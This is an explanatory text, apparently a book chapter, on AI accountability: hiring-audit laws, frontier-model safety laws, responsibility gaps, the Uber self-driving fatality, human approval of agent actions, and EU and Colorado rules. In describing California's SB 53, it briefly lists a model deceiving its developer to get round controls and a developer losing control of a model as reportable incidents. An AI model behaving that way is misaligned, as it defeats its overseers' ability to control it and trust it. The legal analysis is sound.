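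Under Local Law 144, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law doesn't require anyone to check for bias by age or disability, or whether the tool picks people who can do the job. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men complies if it publishes that figure, although it may be breaking other laws. Deng and colleagues want regulators to put substantive accountability ahead of the procedural compliance that Local Law 144 mostly requires.

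The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. An employer that rejects everyone outside the software's top thirty seems to be covered, and so needs an audit. Another employer using the same software can argue that it doesn't need one if it gives the score and years of experience equal weight.

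Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers complied. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

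Wright and colleagues give seven possible reasons for a missing document, and some of them don't involve breaking the law. The study therefore doesn't show that about 95% of employers were breaking it.

| Why the students may have found nothing | Would this be lawful? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | Yes |
| It uses one but hasn't heard of the law | No |
| It has decided that its tool isn't covered | Yes, if it is right |
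| It is still looking for an auditor | Not if it already uses the tool |
| It had an audit done but kept the results back | No |
| It sends notices by email or post | Yes, for the notice |
| It posted the documents somewhere obscure | Doubtful, since the summary must be easy to find |

The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing document shows that an employer broke the law. They also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell students, so it may not represent shops or warehouses.

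Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that, in their experience, many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then refused to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though Wright and colleagues don't know why. Auditors could also leave out groups that made up less than 2% of the data. A fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups.

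Employers have a fairly rational motive for withholding bad results. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a larger sum in court. The threat of federal enforcement has weakened since the study, because the EEOC has turned away from disparate-impact cases, but workers can still sue.

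### Who checked the city?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement, calling that enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline directed one test caller to take the complaint to the employer it concerned.

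The department had also examined 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about whether auditors were independent. Because both reviews covered only employers that had published something, neither can show much about those that published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report that the law does allow proactive enforcement, but that the department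 rarely uses it. If they are right, the silent employers escape enforcement partly because the city has chosen not to look for them.

The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply, because to complain, an applicant would have to know that software scored her, know that the law covers it, notice that the audit is missing, and then get her complaint past the hotline.

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that forbids employers to use AI with a discriminatory effect, regardless of what they publish. It also bars them from using zip codes as a stand-in for race or other protected traits. Connecticut will require notices but not audits from October 2027, although courts there may consider an employer's bias tests. An earlier version of the Connecticut bill would have made employers state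 the core reasons for rejecting someone, which is the explanation the applicant wants, but legislators removed that requirement.

Wright and colleagues suggest changes that seem well worth making. The law could cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use the score, and employers could file their audits in one public register. These changes would make a missing audit much easier to interpret.

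### Laws for the largest developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed accountability laws for companies that train the most powerful models. All three laws address catastrophic risk, which California defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties.

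| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

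The New York deadline comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the date. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the new office.

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer must not make materially false statements about whether it follows the framework. It can still rewrite the framework, as Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is an improvement on a voluntary promise, because the company has to explain itself and can be penalized for ignoring its own rules. But the state doesn't have to approve the change, so a developer with a poor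 justification can go ahead.

Illinois added the outside audit. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that a draft of SB 53 had also included yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but California dropped them. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the Illinois auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the fee can't depend on the result. The audit report must identify any material departures from the law's framework requirements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

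These rules deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The audit also measures the developer largely against a framework it wrote itself, so a developer with weak rules could pass easily, much as a firm can get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without setting a sensible pass mark. The state receives a redacted report, while the developer keeps the full version.

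Illinois can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company subject to the full set of duties, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity may well worry developers more.

According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, only the attorney general can enforce these laws, and private individuals can't sue under them. This can be defended because catastrophic risks threaten everyone at once, and a state can demand evidence that no individual could get. But the public then depends on an elected official's willingness to act. None of the three laws would help the job applicant, even if the language model behind the CV tool came from a company they cover.

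### What incident counts can show

Regulators and journalists want to know whether AI is doing more harm than it used to. Vincze cites Stanford University's *2026 AI Index*, which reports that the number of incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The database is a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did.

The figure can't show that AI became more dangerous. If people used AI twice as much in 2025, incidents per use fell by about 22%. Journalists may also have become more interested in such stories. But the database includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. Microsoft alone opened more than 600 AI safety or security cases in 2025. The two counts don't measure the same thing, since many of Microsoft's cases may have been flaws that hurt nobody. Still, the comparison suggests that companies know about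 many problems that the public doesn't.

The database is more useful for learning how systems fail. An employer about to buy a hiring tool can look up what went wrong with similar ones.

Compulsory reports should be more reliable, but California's cover very little. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
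- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A theft of model weights that hurt nobody would not have to be reported under the first of these. Some of the incidents that led to the FTC's investigation might not count either, since they happened in tests. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised annual totals, starting in 2027. Those totals could be zero even in a year with serious incidents, because some would not have to be reported. There are good security reasons for this confidentiality, but it leaves the state as the only forum that can question a particular developer about a particular incident.

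### Can staff talk to outsiders?

Boards, auditors and regulators often depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

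The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

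Both accounts could be partly true. Anyone who works with an outside evaluator has to share some confidential information, so the same message could be ordinary work or a serious breach, depending on what the company had authorised. Outsiders can't tell which it was without reading the policies and the messages. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to protect some information, such as unfixed security flaws. But colleagues who see three people lose their jobs in such a dispute will probably say less to evaluators, even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct.

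State law gives such employees only limited protection. SB 53 protects people who disclose catastrophic dangers or violations of the law to regulators or their employer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). A warning sent to METR might not qualify, because METR is neither a regulator nor the researchers' employer. It is also unclear whether the three researchers were reporting a catastrophic danger.

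The Illinois law covers employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents, which would exclude an engineer in another department who discovers a problem. It requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who reported every month, and report to officers and directors every quarter, except any who are implicated. This could work well for a board that wants to know about problems, but an employee who thinks the directors are the problem would need to go to the attorney general.

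Lawmakers could extend the protection to disclosures to an independent evaluator that the company brought in. Companies could also agree in writing, before an evaluation starts, on what staff may share and who settles disputes. Illinois developers will need an arrangement like this by 2028, because auditors will struggle to check how a company follows its framework if its employees are afraid to answer their questions.

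## Responsibility when many people build and use a system

Boards, auditors and regulators that want to impose consequences for a harm have to decide who should bear them. The word "responsible" is confusing here because it can mean that someone caused the harm, had a job that included preventing it, deserves blame for it, or owes compensation for it.

These can fall on four different people. Suppose an update to the CV tool makes it reject every applicant with a career gap:

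- Cause: an engineer installs the update on her manager's instructions. The rejections follow from what she did, but she had no reason to suspect a fault.
- Role: a tester has the job of catching such faults. He found this one and reported it in writing.
- Blame: the manager read his report and told the engineer to go ahead anyway, because a customer was waiting.
- Compensation: the employer may owe the rejected applicants money, even though its recruiters knew nothing about the update.

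The manager also helped cause the rejections, and in practice the four often overlap. Still, two people can argue for a long time about who was "responsible" when one means who caused the rejections and the other means who is to blame.

### The problem of many hands

In the example, only one person behaved badly, but harm often comes from several people's small contributions combined. A language model might rate fluent English slightly higher, the software firm might give writing style more weight, and the employer might raise the cut-off. Each of these could be fairly harmless by itself, but together they could exclude most applicants who learned English as adults. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for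 it.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software. She found many hands at four levels, which she and her co-authors restate in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022):

- Nobody in a company makes all the decisions about a product.
- Different teams write different parts of it, and they often add software from outside.
- The finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable.
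- The hardware can fail too, and it can be hard to tell whether the fault is in the machine, the code or the connection between them.

Machine learning makes this worse, because a company may build on a model that another company trained, and many people will have worked on that model too. But Cooper and colleagues consider tracing the harm a technical problem that people can solve. This seems right for the CV tool. If the firm keeps the tool's old versions, it can run the same CVs through each one and see in which version the rejections began.

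People can also avoid responsibility by blaming the software. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can describe any wrong diagnosis as part of the expected 6% error rate, even if their carelessness caused it.

Another excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Thompson points out in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that if this excused one person, it would excuse each of the others too, and nobody would be responsible. He thinks organisations could usually identify far more individuals as responsible than they do. He also accepts a limit, because the damage from a large oil spill, for example, can exceed what the individual mistakes seem to add up to. He proposes giving named people the job of watching how the organisation works and fixing structures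 that lead to mistakes. He admits that this involves more people, but their duties are clearer.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

When many people build and use a system, there are usually several who might share the blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with learning machines there may be nobody to blame.

With ordinary machines, he writes, responsibility follows control. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. One of his examples of a learning machine is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since the installation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

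1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody has enough control over, or foresight of, what a learning system does in a particular case.
3. So nobody deserves blame for what it does in that case.

Matthias adds that society can't realistically do without such machines, so the gap will keep growing. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes his conclusion seem broader than it is. Even if nobody deserves blame for the executive's wait, the manufacturer might still owe compensation, and somebody might have had the job of testing the lifts.

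The first premise is plausible if it doesn't demand too much foresight. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and couldn't have foreseen the problem. But if she had skipped every inspection for years, she would deserve blame, even though she couldn't have predicted which wheel would come off or when. Thompson applies the same standard to executives. An executive who rewards staff for finishing as fast as possible should know that somebody will probably neglect safety, even without knowing who.

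Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, point out that human conduct has the same gaps in knowledge and control. They cite research suggesting that people often don't know why they acted as they did, and that hunger, tiredness and unconscious stereotypes affect their choices. If blame required full knowledge and control, people could hardly ever blame each other. They acknowledge that researchers dispute some of these findings. A hungry recruiter also has much more control over her own decision than over a neural network's output, so the comparison rules out only a very strict version of the premise that blame requires knowledge and control.

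Vallor and Vierkant think AI creates a different kind of gap. In their view, people hold each other responsible partly to become better at acting responsibly, and this works because both sides are vulnerable to each other. A recruiter who rejects a candidate in person has to face the candidate's disappointment and perhaps anger. The engineers behind the CV tool will probably never meet the candidate, so they can't learn from that reaction.

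The second premise is weaker. An employer may be unable to predict which good applicants its software will reject, but it knew the software would sometimes be wrong and had full control over whether to use it. The usual reply, according to Vallor and Vierkant, is that refusing every unpredictable system would mean giving up some that are safer or more useful overall. That is a good reason to allow such systems, but the people who deploy them still have to take care, just as surgeons have to watch for complications even when surgery is beneficial.

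Ignorance is also a poor excuse for people who caused it themselves. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* uses the philosopher Holly Smith's term "benighting act" for conduct that culpably leaves someone knowing less than she should. A firm that skips its bias tests to avoid seeing the results would be a clear case. The paper also argues that clinicians are culpably ignorant of something whether they use an opaque AI system or refuse to. This seems too harsh, because nobody deserves blame for lacking knowledge that none of her options would have given her.

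These objections leave a much smaller gap, limited to cases in which everyone took reasonable care and the system still did harm. Such cases are not new. Matthias himself mentions accidents for which society blames nobody and shares the cost through taxes and insurance. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the whole issue reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the old question of whether a group can be responsible as a group.

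Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, discuss the argument that AI is like a bridge, which can collapse without anyone having been careless. They object that engineers largely agree on what reasonable care means for a bridge, while people dispute what it means for AI. This objection is fair and gives a reason to set standards of care, but it doesn't show that nobody can be careless until someone has set them.

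### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only the first of four responsibility gaps. The table gives their examples and adds a measure that might help with each gap.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | An avoidable crash involving an automated car, which no individual could predict or prevent | Standards of care that people know in advance |
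| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own actions to others | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis | A model whose reasons the doctor can read |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to a public forum | A government that relies on a private company's AI system | Contracts that give officials and auditors access |
| Active responsibility | People who know they should prevent harm, and are able and motivated to | Engineers or managers who look only at the technical benefits | Clear duties, with time and training to carry them out |

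The four gaps have different causes, and some can arise without machine learning, as in a large bureaucracy that uses paper forms. A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. If the law made hospitals pay for every wrong diagnosis, an injured patient would get her money, but her doctor still couldn't explain what had happened.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was sitting in the driver's seat, ready, in theory, to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

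| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a bend, and an attentive driver would have had Herzberg in view |
| 1.2 | The system determined that a collision was imminent, and held back the brakes for one second |
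| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer away |

Every time the system reclassified Herzberg, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The company had added the one-second delay because the system produced false alarms, and relied on the driver to act during that second.

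Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one. A camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. The video from this trip showed that Vasquez spent nearly a third of it looking down.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed contributing factors including Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board doesn't assign blame when it names a probable cause. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the crash "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency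 Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

Only the backup driver, Vasquez, the last person in the chain of responsibility, faced criminal charges. The Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) decided whether to charge Uber, because the local prosecutors had worked with the company before, and found "no basis for criminal liability", as WAMC's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* (2019) reported. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

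This was not a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, because Uber could have foreseen the danger even though nobody could have predicted the exact series of wrong classifications. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its drivers had occasionally met people crossing a road away from a crosswalk, and their training covered it. Uber could also have done more about the danger. After the crash, it changed the frequency of its radars so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. When a British research centre restaged the crash with a standard Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. The prosecutor's decision doesn't clear Uber's managers of moral blame, because people can deserve blame for carelessness that isn't a crime.

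The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a position like Vasquez's. AIhub summarises the idea as absorbing the blame when an automated system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The term fits Vasquez only in part, because she did something wrong. Phone records showed she was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. Her lawyers said the programme was playing on the passenger seat and she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone. If they were right, Uber would bear more of the blame, but she still wasn't watching the road.

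Her fault doesn't reduce Uber's, though, because blame isn't a fixed quantity to be divided up. When a company gives someone a job people do badly, and that person does it badly, both can deserve blame.

AIhub adds that people in this position prevent many failures, and the AI gets the credit. If every week a recruiter quietly reinstates good applicants whom the CV tool rejected, her managers may conclude that the tool works well.

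### When a reviewer can fairly take the blame

Many companies have a person check what an AI system does, and it is tempting to blame her when something goes wrong. Since blame requires some foresight and control, this is fair only if she has:

- knowledge of what the system is about to do and how it tends to fail
- time to look at it and think
- authority to refuse
- means to intervene, such as a brake or a stop button that works.

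Vasquez had all four, as long as she was watching. She had been trained on the system, it was her job to take over, and the brakes and steering worked. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. But she couldn't wait for the system to recognise the danger, because it did so 1.2 seconds before impact and the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop. The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Probably no one can, which is why Uber's plan depended on constant attention.

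The NTSB reviewed studies of simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and concluded that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. They become more complacent as the system improves, because people who almost never encounter a failure stop looking for one. Vasquez's lapse was much more serious than a wandering mind, but Uber should have expected some of its drivers to stop paying attention.

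The research behind this conclusion dates from 2010 or earlier and mostly concerns people who watch a process continuously. A recruiter who checks decisions one by one can at least stop and think, but careful reading may not be enough to catch bias. The hiring models that Karvonen and Marks tested in 2025 showed no sign of their bias in what they wrote, so a recruiter would have had to compare results across many candidates to notice it.

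The same conditions apply to someone who approves an AI agent's actions. Suppose the employer gives a recruiter an agent that sorts applications, writes to candidates and books interviews, but needs her approval for each step. It sends her 200 requests a day. If she needs two minutes to check each one properly, the day's requests take six hours and 40 minutes. If her manager allows an hour, she has 18 seconds for each.

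| Condition | She can fairly answer for her approval if | She can't if |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The request shows which candidates it concerns and why | It only asks "Send 40 rejection emails?" |
| Time | She gets no more requests than she can check | She has 18 seconds |
| Authority | She can refuse without consequences for herself | Her manager complains whenever she slows things down |
| Means | The agent waits for her answer, and she can shut it off | It has already sent the emails |

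Some agents, such as Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, let users give permission in advance. If the recruiter tells the agent to reject everyone it considers unsuitable, she hasn't approved any particular rejection, but she has made a choice much like the employer's decision to use unpredictable software. She can answer for that choice if she knew roughly how often the agent makes mistakes.

Even if all four conditions are met, the recruiter may stop noticing errors if 199 out of 200 requests are fine. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift with a break after two, and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The employer could similarly help the recruiter stay alert by letting harmless actions through without approval, so she can concentrate on those that are hard to undo. It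 could also slip in a few deliberately wrong requests, without letting the agent act on them, and count how many she catches. If she works conscientiously but catches only three out of ten, whoever designed the process knows that her approval is a poor safeguard, and is more responsible than she is when a real mistake gets through.

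## How duties are divided between developers and deployers

The employer could give its recruiter more time to check her AI agent's proposed actions, or the firm that sold the agent could have designed it to need fewer approvals. Legislators, courts and contract negotiators have to decide which of the two must act. A good starting point is to give each duty to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made famous in a 1970 book about accidents.

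Suppose 1,000 employers use the same CV-screening tool, and it marks down people with career gaps. The software firm could fix the model once for $200,000. Otherwise, each employer would have to find and correct the bad scores itself for $5,000, or $5 million in total. The duty to fix the problem should therefore go to the firm. It will probably pass on the cost, but that adds only $200 to each employer's bill.

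Suppose the recruiters at one hospital have stopped reading the CVs of anyone who scores below 60, although the instructions tell them to read every CV. The software firm sees only normal scores, and would have to watch people work at 1,000 employers to find such problems. The hospital can discover the problem by talking to its recruiters for an afternoon, so it should have the duty to check how they use the scores.

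The principle has limits because preventing some harms requires both parties. For example, the firm can't test its tool on nurses without data from hospitals. The principle also doesn't settle who should pay for a harm afterwards. An applicant can't know whether the model or the recruiters caused her rejection, so it may be fairer to let her claim compensation from either company and have the companies divide the cost.

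### One hiring tool under the EU AI Act

Suppose a German employer licenses a CV-screening product from a software firm, which built it on another company's general-purpose model. The European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, so the EU AI Act will put duties on all three companies. The table summarises the main ones, mostly drawn from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

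| Company | Role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model; give the software firm the information it needs to build on it; publish a summary of the training content |
| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks and check the data; assess the product against the Act before selling it; write instructions that state its accuracy and foreseeable risks; keep technical documentation for 10 years; fix or withdraw a product that breaks the rules |
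| Employer | Deployer | Follow the instructions; give oversight to trained people with authority; check that the data it feeds in are relevant; monitor the tool, and stop using it and report if it becomes dangerous; keep the logs it controls for at least six months; tell staff and applicants about the tool |

This division mostly gives each duty to the party that can most easily prevent the harm. The software firm does the work that would be wasteful to repeat at every employer, and the employer monitors what happens in its own office. The firm must also describe the tool's limits to the employer, and the employer must report serious incidents to the firm.

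The rejected applicant receives notice that the employer uses the tool. Article 86 of the Act also lets people ask a deployer to explain what role a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them, and the main elements of that decision.

One weak point is that the software firm assesses its own hiring tool, with no outside body involved. Another is that a private employer using the tool doesn't have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment, although it knows far more about its applicants than the software firm does. The assessment would describe who might be harmed and how people could complain. Article 27 requires one only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and banks and other companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance.

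### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, the employer takes on all the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name on the tool. A recruitment chain might sell the software firm's product to its branches as "TalentMatch", for example. The Act leaves room for a contract that allocates the work differently.
- It makes a substantial modification, meaning a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects whether the tool complies. Retraining the model on the employer's own past hires could count. Moving the cut-off within a range that the firm had already tested probably wouldn't.
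- It gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. An employer that asks an ordinary office chatbot to rank 300 CVs seems to do this.

In the third case, a manager who pastes CVs into a chatbot to avoid paying for specialist software could leave the company with more duties than if it had bought the software. This makes sense because nobody has tested the chatbot for hiring, but it may surprise small employers, since few managers will think of themselves as AI providers.

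The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must still help the new one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, specifies that the original provider must supply enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing.

A provider doesn't have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This is understandable, since a chatbot company shouldn't have to support uses it forbids. But one sentence in the terms can leave the employer with all the provider's duties and without the evidence needed to fulfil them. If a chatbot company knows that thousands of customers use its system to rank CVs anyway, it could probably prevent the harm more cheaply than those customers can.

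### The 2026 delay

The high-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit, were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI moved them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament approved the changes on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

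The main reason was that companies had no technical standards to follow. According to the European Parliament's research service, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard for the Act, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has delayed the requirements without fixing this. Others could object that the delay leaves people less protected. An applicant rejected by the CV tool in 2027 will have to rely on older data protection and discrimination laws, and nobody has promised that the standards will be ready by December of that year.

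The duties in the table barely changed, so "cosmetic" describes them fairly, but it understates a few other changes. Deployers, like developers, may now use specially protected data to look for bias, so the employer could test the tool on its own applicants, though the amendment doesn't require it to. The EU also weakened the rule on training. Companies used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

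### Paying for injuries

The AI Act relies mainly on regulators and fines. Compensation comes from other laws, including the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care.

Suppose an AI health app tells a woman that her calf pain is a muscle strain, and she nearly dies of a blood clot. She must prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. If her case is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over evidence. If the technology is so complex that the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume either one once she shows that it is likely.

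A person harmed by a defective product may be able to claim from the maker of a defective component, such as the underlying model, as well as from the product's manufacturer. A deployer that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer itself, much as it would become a provider under the AI Act. Neither the component maker nor such a deployer can use a contract to exclude its liability to the person harmed.

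The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted personal data. It doesn't cover discrimination, or lost wages that don't result from such harm, so it won't help the job applicant. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Colorado starts again

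In 2024 Colorado passed the first American state law on AI in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), an article by the privacy group EPIC. The law would have required reasonable care from developers and deployers, as well as yearly impact assessments. It never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement in April 2026, about two months before the law was due to start.

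On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing Colorado's AI Act. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that legislators dropped the duty of care and the yearly assessments after critics argued that these requirements would stifle innovation. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

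Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the software firm must tell employers what its CV tool is for, what kinds of data trained it, where it fails and how people should review its output. It must also tell them about important updates. The employer must give applicants notice. If it rejects an applicant, it must send them a plain description of the decision and the tool's role in it within 30 days.

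She can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer, correct false information about herself, and request a human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the decision, and must look at the evidence rather than simply default to the score. The definition doesn't require enough time for the review, which the recruiter with 18 seconds per request also lacked. The employer has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the applicant can correct a wrong employment date but not the score itself.

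These rights would still give her much more than she had at the start, when nobody had to give her an answer. But the replacement law mostly helps people after a bad decision, while the old one would have pushed companies to prevent it. The state's attorney general can still put some pressure on companies by seeking up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to fix a problem first, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

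People can't sue under the new law, but they can still sue for discrimination under older ones. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* explains that, under the new law, courts will divide fault in those cases by relative responsibility. If an applicant wins $100,000 and the court finds the software firm 70% responsible, the firm owes $70,000 and the employer $30,000. If the firm has gone bankrupt, the applicant may get only the $30,000, unless another law makes the employer liable for the whole sum.

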